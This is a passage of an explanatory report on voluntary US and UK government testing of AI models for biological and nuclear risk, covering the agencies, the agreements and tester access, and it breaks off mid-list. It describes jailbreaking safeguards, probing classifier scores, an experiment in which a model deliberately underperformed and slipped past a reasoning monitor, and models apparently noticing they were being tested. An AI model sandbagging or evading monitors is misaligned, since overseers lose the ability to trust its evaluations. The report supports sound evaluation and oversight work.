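# Voluntary government testing of AI models for biological and nuclear risk, and how AI companies present it as biodefense

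## Who tests AI models for biological and nuclear risk, and why

Since 2023, the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have voluntarily let government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom test their models for signs that they could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, in which officials get access to a model before the public does. The companies count this testing among their contributions to biodefense, the effort to prevent, detect and contain outbreaks of disease, especially deliberate ones.

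The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) exist to test AI. The other government bodies that do this testing, the US Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its national laboratories, are much older and grew out of nuclear weapons work.

### Uplift

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a large part of the world's published science. A model that can explain to a student why an experiment failed can explain it just as well to someone who wants to hurt people. The extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model is called uplift. Uplift is always a comparison, so its size depends heavily on the baseline.

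FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a news report from October 2026, treats uplift as any help a user gets beyond what they already know. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* uses a stricter baseline, comparing people who have an AI system with people who have existing tools such as internet search. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people complete a harmless laboratory task unaided, 20% with a search engine and 30% with a model. The model's uplift is then 28 percentage points over unaided knowledge but only 10 over search.

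How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. A novice may not know what order to do things in, or how to tell whether a step has failed, and a model can explain both. An expert already knows this and would mostly gain speed, or help outside their own speciality. But the expert starts much closer to success, so a small gain may matter more. UK AISI therefore designs its tests around the type of user it is worried about. If that user is a novice, the questions should sound like a novice's, and testers may take them directly from recorded conversations with novices.

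In May 2024 most of the concern was about the knowledge that models could give people. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, compared the models of the day to a better, uncensored search engine. He expected the problem to change once companies built agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, since these might help a malicious person act as well as learn. Companies now sell such agents widely.

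### What governments know that companies do not

To check whether its model answers questions about nuclear weapons design correctly, a company needs the correct answers, which are secret. US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Government scientists with security clearances can lawfully read and write these answers, but company staff without clearances cannot.

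Biology is different because most of the relevant science is in open journals, and a company can hire biologists who have read it. But the company lacks intelligence about who is trying to make biological weapons, by what route, and where earlier attempts went wrong. A test of dangerous knowledge is only as good as its designers' understanding of how an attack would happen, and the AI Security Institute notes that a detailed understanding often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. The institute describes national security expertise as the benefit that only government testers offer.

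Independence is a separate argument for government testing, and it would hold even if nothing were secret. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times in a profile that The Star ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The two arguments conflict slightly, because testers who rely on secrets cannot show the public all their work. UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

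### The four institutions

Sunak says UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. He announced the institute that November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher. By May 2026 the institute had about 100 staff, recruited from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It has no regulatory power and, according to The Star, its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models.

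On 14 February 2025 the British government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Ministers said it would focus on crime and serious threats to national security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change made little difference to its work on biology, because chemical and biological misuse had been a priority from the first year. The institute also kept some of its social research, and in 2026 it was still studying how chatbots manipulate people. In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

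The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and standards and does not license or ban products. The institute signed its first memoranda of understanding with AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

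Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI on 3 June 2025, MeriTalk reported. A week earlier, he had described the plan at an awards ceremony and said of AI, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave the centre new duties that had little to do with safety in the older sense. It was to look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

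NIST's page for the centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still lists biosecurity, along with cybersecurity and chemical weapons, as an example of the risks the centre should study. Nuclear weapons are not among the examples. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations, and it coordinates with the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, which hold the classified knowledge.

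In an executive order of late September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". By mid-October, CAISI had become CAISSI, its newest name. The agreements and most of the test reports predate the change.

The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but who now directs it is less clear. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it, and that three of its senior staff would move to the White House. An Associated Press investigation, available as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, found in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader, only the head of NIST as acting director, and had stopped publishing its research. That last finding needs some qualification, because NIST has issued guidance on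 incidents in AI training and evaluation under the CAISI name, and the centre's page carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. Public reporting on American models does seem to have stopped. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

Congress created the NNSA in 1999 as a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department, and it opened the following year. It maintains the American nuclear arsenal and works to prevent others from acquiring nuclear weapons or the material to make them. It kept its name through the renamings of 2025.

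The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors manage nearly all of them. The NNSA oversees three: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, dates from 1943 and built the first atomic bombs. It has also employed biologists for decades, partly because the government wanted to know how radiation affects living things. An AI company that works with Los Alamos on biology is therefore working with an NNSA laboratory, even though the subject has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

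### Capability tests and safeguards tests

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might describe a routine procedure for copying a harmless piece of DNA, say that it produced no copies, and ask the model for the likely cause. An expert then grades the model's answer.

A safeguards test measures whether someone can get past a model's protections. For example, if a company has trained its chatbot never to give out a chocolate cake recipe, testers might reword the request, pretend to work for the company, or write a program that sends thousands of variations. The safeguards have failed if the chatbot gives out any recipe, even a bad one. The Star reports that in 2026 a UK AISI team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot this way.

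Confusing capability tests with safeguards tests leads to bad conclusions. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score close to zero on a capability test, even if it could answer them. Testers avoid this problem by asking the company for a version without the refusals, or by breaking the safeguards first. A safeguards test may extract an answer that turns out to be useless. Neither result is an estimate of danger by itself. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a moderately capable one whose safeguards can be broken in an afternoon.

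Some tests measure both what models can do and whether they hold back when a question seems risky. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre, covers work with both good and bad uses. Scale tried it on roughly 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. According to FedScoop, even when models recognised a possible harmful use, they answered in most cases. The set leans towards ambiguous questions that a working chemist might ask, so an answer is not always a failure. It is more worrying that the models' willingness to answer did not track the balance of risk and benefit.

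Capability testing itself comes in grades, and the AI Security Institute has described a plan with three tiers:

- Automated question sets, which software marks against experts' rubrics, take one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- If these suggest a relevant jump in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks drawing out the model's full ability by hand, with some help from outside experts.
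- A large jump or a worrying finding leads to full red-teaming, in which experts play the adversary, and perhaps to an uplift study with human participants. This takes several weeks.

The first step is the weak point, because if the cheap test misses a real ability, nobody orders the expensive one. The institute calls it an open question how far results at one tier can stand in for those at the next. Realism is also limited at every tier. Having volunteers make a weapon would be unethical, so testers choose harmless tasks that require similar skills, and then have to show that success at the harmless task is informative about the harmful one. For such reasons, the institute thought the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe, and offered them as a snapshot of what a model could do at the time.

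### Why nuclear work counts as biodefense

Nuclear weapons come up in discussions of disease because officials and companies plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. Emergency services and armed forces used the term CBRN long before AI companies existed. Biden's 2023 executive order adopted it, and so did the companies in their policies on dangerous capabilities. An announcement about "CBRN testing" may therefore be based mostly on nuclear or mostly on biological work, and a reader has to look closely to see which.

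When Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier for nuclear questions in August 2025, the company presented the partnership as a blueprint for others. The approach may not transfer well to biology. One agency holds most nuclear secrets, and a bomb needs scarce, closely guarded material. Biological knowledge is spread over thousands of laboratories and journals, much of it has medical uses, and no single agency can distinguish dangerous questions from ordinary ones with the same authority.

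### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The organisations that test AI models for biological and nuclear risk also test them for computer hacking, which took up much of the public record in 2026, and the later entries below reflect this. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a test of hacking ability. UK AISI's latest results are also about hacking. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in just over five hours, in the institute's first use of an exercise that had taken five months to build.

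- November 2023: At Bletchley Park, 11 countries and the leading AI companies agree to collaborate on safety tests, and Sunak announces the British institute.
- April 2024: The UK and the US sign a memorandum to coordinate their institutes' testing.
- 29 August 2024: NIST announces that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give the US institute access to major new models.
- 14 February 2025: The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
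- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
- August 2025: Anthropic and the NNSA announce their nuclear classifier.
- April 2026: UK AISI tests Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model and publishes findings six days after the company announces it.
- 3 August 2026: The White House says its testing framework is final; the text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
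- Late September 2026: Trump orders the change to "Super Intelligence", and leading AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham cites a UK AISI letter which warns that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

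## What the agreements with governments say

The American government has not published its agreements with AI companies, though the main presidential documents on AI testing are public. Outsiders know the agreements mostly from press releases a few paragraphs long. The White House has released even less about the framework it finished in August 2026, so most of what the public knows about its terms comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

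### The promises at Bletchley

The first promises were oral. In June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. This wording doesn't guarantee access before release, because priority access could begin on the day a model goes on sale.

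A written version followed on 2 November 2023, at the end of the summit, in a statement by the summit's chair. It recorded that governments and companies would work together to test new models before and after release, including for risks to national security. The companies listed include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The statement is a record of a meeting, so no court could enforce it, and a company could leave the arrangement by not handing over its next model.

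Anthropic still worked with the British institute to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, co-founder Jack Clark wrote, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The release came two months before Anthropic signed with the American institute. A private contract may have governed the British test, but Clark did not mention one.

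### The August 2024 memoranda

According to Jackson, the memoranda of understanding that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute are not legally binding. NIST announced them in a press release that summarises them but does not reproduce their text.

According to that summary, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. This falls short of a promise to give access every time, and NIST did not explain who decides whether a model is major. If OpenAI had retrained an existing model on biology papers and sold it under the old name, it is unclear whether the institute would have had a claim to see it. NIST also did not specify how long before release the institute would receive a model, so two days and two months would both count as pre-deployment access.

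In a statement quoted by SC Media, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" and said it was important for this to happen at the national level. Jackson took the second remark as a dig at SB-1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature was passing that same week. If the bill had become law, companies would have faced penalties for violating it, whereas they face none for ignoring their memorandums.

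The institute planned to give the two companies suggestions, prepared with its British counterpart, for making their models safer. NIST's announcement does not mention publishing the results, requiring a company to act on them, classified testing, or how a party leaves the agreement. The lack of exit terms matters little legally, since either side can simply stop cooperating with a non-binding document, but a notice period would have given the other side some warning.

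NIST had presented the memoranda as building on Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the memoranda stayed in place. That September, NIST (2025) reported that the renamed centre had recently worked with both companies, and with UK AISI, to find security weaknesses in the companies' systems.

### The national security memorandum and the TRAINS Taskforce

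On 24 October 2024, Biden set out which agency would test for what, which the August memoranda had not done. His national security memorandum on AI, a presidential directive that binds federal agencies but not companies, made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. The institute was to lead the unclassified tests, including those for biological and chemical weapons. The Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, was to test models for nuclear risk. This split may explain why the centre's page still lists biosecurity among its subjects but not nuclear weapons.

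Biden also set deadlines. Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two of the most capable models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The NNSA had to develop a quick way to test models' nuclear knowledge, using both classified and unclassified material, and work out how a company could lawfully and securely transfer a model to government facilities. For classified testing in biology and chemistry, he asked agencies only for a plan and a pilot project, so this work was less advanced in biology than in the nuclear field.

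The institute had to report its findings to the president at least once a year, but had no duty to make them public. The memorandum has a classified annex, which may contain terms on testing.

On 20 November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring the agencies' experts together. Its first members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. They were to jointly develop tests and run red-teaming exercises on subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security. The taskforce gives the Commerce Department access to people who know the secret information that a realistic test may need.

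### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, Trump's AI strategy of July 2025. NIST did not explain what the renegotiation changed. Comparing the two announcements is the nearest substitute for comparing the texts of the agreements.

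| Term | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; OpenAI and Anthropic on new terms |
| Legal form | Memorandum of understanding, not binding | "Agreements"; NIST does not give the legal form |
| Models covered | "Major new models", without a definition | Frontier models, without a definition |
| Start of access | Before release; no number of days | Before release; no number of days |
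| Who may take part | The US institute, with UK AISI helping on feedback | Evaluators from across the US government |
| Classified testing | No mention | Allowed |
| Findings | Suggestions to the company on safety | Information-sharing and voluntary product improvements |
| How a party leaves | No mention | No mention |

The legal form is less certain than in 2024, because "agreement" can refer to a non-binding memorandum or to a contract. NIST can sign binding research contracts with companies, and it did so with the members of a consortium that advised the institute. However, the announcement does not mention a penalty or any duty to delay a release while testing continues.

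The clearest change is that experts from other agencies may now join an evaluation. In 2024 the institute was the only American body that NIST named as a tester. Experts from other agencies also regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. A company that signs with a standards agency may therefore find staff from the Energy Department or an intelligence agency testing its model. Their involvement helps with biological and nuclear questions, as does the permission to test in classified settings, though the public is unlikely to see the results of classified tests.

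NIST also wrote that developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this statement doesn't establish whether they have to.

The announcement refers to national security risks in general and does not name biology, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* includes biosecurity among the centre's core subjects. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's agreements cover tests of its models and safeguards, and work on "national security and large-scale public safety risks". That phrase could include a deliberate epidemic, but her examples were cyberattacks and other crime.

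By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not break the figure down by subject, so it does not show how many were biology tests.

### British memoranda with companies

Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time. Fox Business describes it in a single sentence as governing testing and evaluation, and gives none of its terms.

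The British government has published more about its agreements with some other companies. Its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, from February 2025, and OpenAI, from July 2025, are online. Both are short and voluntary, and they deal mainly with the economy, such as how the state might use the companies' products in public services. Each refers to cooperation with UK AISI in general terms, without specifying when the institute gets an unreleased model, which tests it may run or what happens to the results.

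Google DeepMind signed a memorandum with the institute itself in December 2025. The company presented it as an agreement on safety research, with topics such as how to monitor a model's reasoning. Biological weapons were not among the main topics. The detailed terms of pre-deployment testing in Britain are presumably in other documents. Those terms are about as opaque as the American ones, even though some of the British documents are public.

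### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the May agreements, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second way for a company to show the government an unreleased model. The full text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Trump's order gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security. It required them to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but did not mention CAISI.

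The agencies develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking, and set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model reaches that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

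Under the order, the 30 days end when a company gives the model to selected outside organisations. Some news reports wrongly say they end at public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September. If the period ended at public release, they would get it a month later.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer three and still comply. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, but Trump declined to sign it. CBS News reported that he said he did not want the government to slow innovation. The difference matters for biology because, by UK AISI's estimates, going from automated questions to a full study with human participants would probably take more than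 30 days unless testers ran some of the stages at the same time.

In the order, Trump specified that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises the government to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Agencies therefore cannot cite the section as authority for a licensing scheme, but Congress could still create one, and the government keeps its powers under other laws.

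In June, the same month, the government used such a power to place Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls. This in effect took them off the market, and the government then worked with the company on their security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A company that has watched this happen to a competitor may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). That is wrong as a description of the order's text, but more plausible as a prediction of how companies will behave.

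The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Trump told the agencies to measure only hacking ability, which alone determines whether a model is covered. A model built for protein research might be able to help someone make a pathogen but be too poor at hacking to meet the threshold. Once officials have a covered model, the order does not stop them from asking it about biology, but they have no instruction to do so. CAISI's biological work under its own agreements is separate.

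### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a framework. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House declared the framework final on 3 August without disclosing the measures used in the tests or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others to go over what Forlini called the current draft. She could not tell whether it was finished. By 6 August, Nolan had reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the framework.

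Nolan gives the most detailed account, based on unnamed sources and on other outlets' reports:

- The framework covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. Officials had not clearly defined the last two terms.
- Companies should submit a model when it is close to ready for launch, and not an early version.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
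- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees may have only limited use of it.

The last of these terms would go further than anything NIST has announced, because companies often use a new model internally for weeks before selling it. But the term comes from reporting by the news outlet Axios, relayed by Nolan, and outsiders can't check how strict it is without the text.

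It is unclear whether the framework covers biology. Stanciuc describes it as a test of hacking ability, which fits the order. Nolan's account makes it slightly more plausible that biology is included, because a biological weapon is a national security risk. Based on the public evidence, the framework is about hacking, and a company that cited its participation as a contribution to biodefense would need to show that officials had asked about biology.

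Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. This is a serious gap for biology because anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous questions, and the developer cannot take it back. Some companies that release open-weight models also worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

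Trump's order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, and Forlini could not establish why the agencies also hid the framework itself. There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret, because a developer could train a model on published questions, and a published threshold might show an adversary what the government fears. The argument is much weaker for rules about how long a review lasts or who conducts it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the most important technology in the world should not have "secret, voluntary rules". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that in the European Union, the criteria that place an AI system in a risk tier are public.

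As of September, the White House had still given no sign of when it might release the text, according to CBS News, and it is unclear whether it has released it since. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman told Axios. He called the process "productive", but no results have been published to check this against.

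### Developers with no known agreement

In June the New York Times reported that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, and that officials had been pressing it by email to submit its models. Tom's Hardware had overlooked Meta when it reported, at the time NIST announced the May agreements, that every major American developer now took part in voluntary testing before release. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the account of the emails rests on the New York Times's reporting and that Meta has not publicly confirmed what was in them.

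Meta spokesman Francis Brennan told the Times that the company was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon", according to Quartz (2026). No signing appears to have been announced since. Meta was named in the Bletchley statement and belonged to the consortium that supported the American institute, but neither gave CAISI a right to see its models. The White House meeting in August did not give CAISI that right either. Meta attended and, if Nolan's account is right, accepted the framework, but the framework is separate from CAISI's agreements and seems to be about hacking.

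The gap matters more now that Meta's models are more capable. In October 2026 the company released Muse Wonder. In its model card, a document similar to a system card, Meta reported that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta judged the risk to be moderate or lower. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) summarises the card and does not mention a government test. One may still have taken place, and Meta has promised a fuller safety report.

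Amazon and Nvidia also develop models, but neither appears in NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements. They may have unannounced agreements. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have no known agreement with CAISI either. CAISI can test any model they release for public download, but only after its release.

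## What access the testers were given

The agreements promise access to models without defining it. Access can mean three days of sending questions to a nearly finished chatbot, or several months with unprotected versions and the company's own notes on their weaknesses. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, developers still decide which kind to give, and testers often can only send a model prompts and read its replies.

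### What prompting alone can show

Researchers call this black-box access because testers see only what goes into the model and what comes out. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. With white-box access, testers can inspect the whole model and alter it. Outside-the-box access covers related material, such as training data, source code and company documents.

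*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to prompt a model and read its outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain why prompting gives weak evidence. There are far too many possible prompts to sample properly, so the result depends heavily on which techniques the testers try. If one phrasing in 10,000 gets a model to explain a dangerous step, testers who try 1,000 phrasings at random have about a 10% chance of finding one that works, and will most likely report that the model always refused. An attacker with more time, or a better idea of which phrasings to try, may still succeed.

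*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends prompting as the minimum for an informative audit, because prompting's results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the same method works on any model, and it carries fewer risks than deeper access. These advantages don't make prompting sufficient on its own. If a tester gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot with its normal safeguards on, a customer could too, and nobody has to look inside the model to confirm it. If the tester gets nothing, the model may be safe or the tester may have run out of ideas. Prompting is therefore weakest when it produces a clean result, which is the result a company would most like to cite at a launch.

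Researchers do not use the labels consistently. Charnock and colleagues count testing a model with its safeguards removed as black-box access, because the tester still only enters prompts and reads outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not. A claim that testers had "black-box access" could therefore describe very different arrangements, so it is more useful to ask about each part of access separately.

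### Time and version

The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Giving testers a model for the full 30 days in Trump's June 2026 order would just meet this standard, because 30 days contain 20 to 22 weekdays.

Companies have often given testers much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. By their account, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. By UK AISI's estimates, a week would barely be enough for automated question sets, the least demanding tier of testing, and would be too short for an uplift study with human participants.

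With three weeks or less, testers can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. A model can also look more dangerous than it is if testers don't have time to check a surprising result.

The AI Security Institute saves time by designing its experiments, and even drafting its reports, before a model arrives. This also makes it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the result. But the institute can't design experiments in advance for an ability that nobody expected.

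Short access was still a problem in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo had three days with Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Apollo found little misbehaviour but said this was not substantial evidence either way, because its time was limited and the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. UK AISI was also short of time and could not complete some of its planned tests. None of this work was about biology, but a biology tester with three days would have the same difficulty.

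Companies can give testers more time by handing over an early version of a model. But they keep training the model until shortly before release, so the early version may differ from the one customers get. If a company adds training on biology papers after the handover, the test may understate what the released model can do. If it adds only refusal training, the capability results may still hold, but the safeguards results will be out of date. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, but it called the definition of "sufficiently similar" an open scientific question.

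### Safeguards-removed models

Refusals can hide enough of a model's knowledge to change a conclusion. For example, one of OpenAI's own biology tests of Astra had 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%, based on the most common expert answer to each question. Astra scored 63%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct.

OpenAI counts refused questions as correct, which gives a cautious upper limit on the model's score. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and also tested Astra, leaves them out of the calculation. If a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30, its raw score is 50%, but OpenAI's method gives 80% and SecureBio's gives about 71%. All three figures depend on an assumption about the 30 refusals. Testers who have a version of the model without safeguards can ask it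 those 30 questions and mark the answers.

A model with its safeguards removed has still been trained differently from the released one, which can affect more than its willingness to answer. On a test of predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a version without safeguards scored 0.35 (higher is better). OpenAI reported the better result, which seems sensible when the aim is to find out how much a model can do.

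Models with their safeguards removed are also useful for testing safeguards. A jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, sometimes produces an answer too garbled to use. Testers can compare a jailbroken answer with the unprotected model's answer to the same question to judge how much the jailbreak reduced the model's ability.

### The model's written reasoning

Most advanced models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers may see only a summary. A tester who can read the full chain of thought has a better chance of telling whether a model lacks information or is withholding it. For example, a model asked why a routine DNA-copying procedure failed might give a vague reply, even though its reasoning shows that it had identified the cause and decided not to mention it.

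This evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. Astra underperformed on instruction, so the experiment is not evidence that it does so of its own accord in biology tests.

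UK AISI found a similar change. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. The institute could still understand most of what Astra wrote, though more of its phrases were unclear. In long simulated hacking exercises, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, so a tester who received only the summaries could have missed most of the reasoning.

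### Classifier outputs and internal documents

A tester attacking a classifier from outside learns only whether it blocked the request. A tester who can also see the classifier's score learns much more. Suppose the chatbot that must never give out a chocolate cake recipe has a classifier that blocks any request scoring above 0.5. One rewording of the request scores 0.95 and another scores 0.6. Both are blocked and look the same from outside, but a tester who can see the scores knows that the second was close and can build on it.

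Internal documents help testers decide where to look. A company's content policy shows what its safeguards should block, and a description of the safeguards' design shows which checks run on a request and in what order. Companies can also share the results of their own tests, but may give very little detail. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, once received only an assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not check this assurance.

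If testers who know a safeguard's design break it, this does not show how easily an outsider could, but if they fail, the safeguard has passed a much harder test than outsiders would have given it. A practical reason to give testers inside information is that it partly makes up for attackers' advantages. Attackers may have months and can share what they learn, while testers may have a week.

### Fine-tuning and weights

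Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the tester chooses. A few hundred well-chosen examples might undo a model's refusals or bring out an ability that prompting did not reveal, so fine-tuning gives testers a better estimate of the most a model could do. Testing this way matters most for open-weight models and for closed models that customers can fine-tune.

Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its words also saves testers time, which matters when they have only a few days. A model that picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question once may have been almost certain or nearly guessing. Testers who can only prompt the model must ask the question many times to find out, while those who can see the probabilities can often tell from a single attempt.

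The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Testers with full access to them can examine the model's internal states as it runs and alter them to see how it responds. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used these methods to find abilities that prompting had missed entirely. Much of this research used open-weight models because outsiders could obtain them. The same methods would probably work on the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic, but there is little public evidence that they do.

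Governments do not appear to receive the weights in ordinary testing. Anthropic states in its Transparency Hub, a web page on its safety practices updated in July 2026, that external evaluations run through an application programming interface (API), which lets testers' software send requests to a model on the company's servers. Nuclear testing may be an exception, since Claude has run in a Top Secret environment for the NNSA.

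### What OpenAI and Anthropic provided in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with CAISI and UK AISI. The posts are among the most detailed public accounts of the access companies have given government testers.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, in July and of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI lists five things that it provided:

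- prototypes of its safeguards that it had not made public
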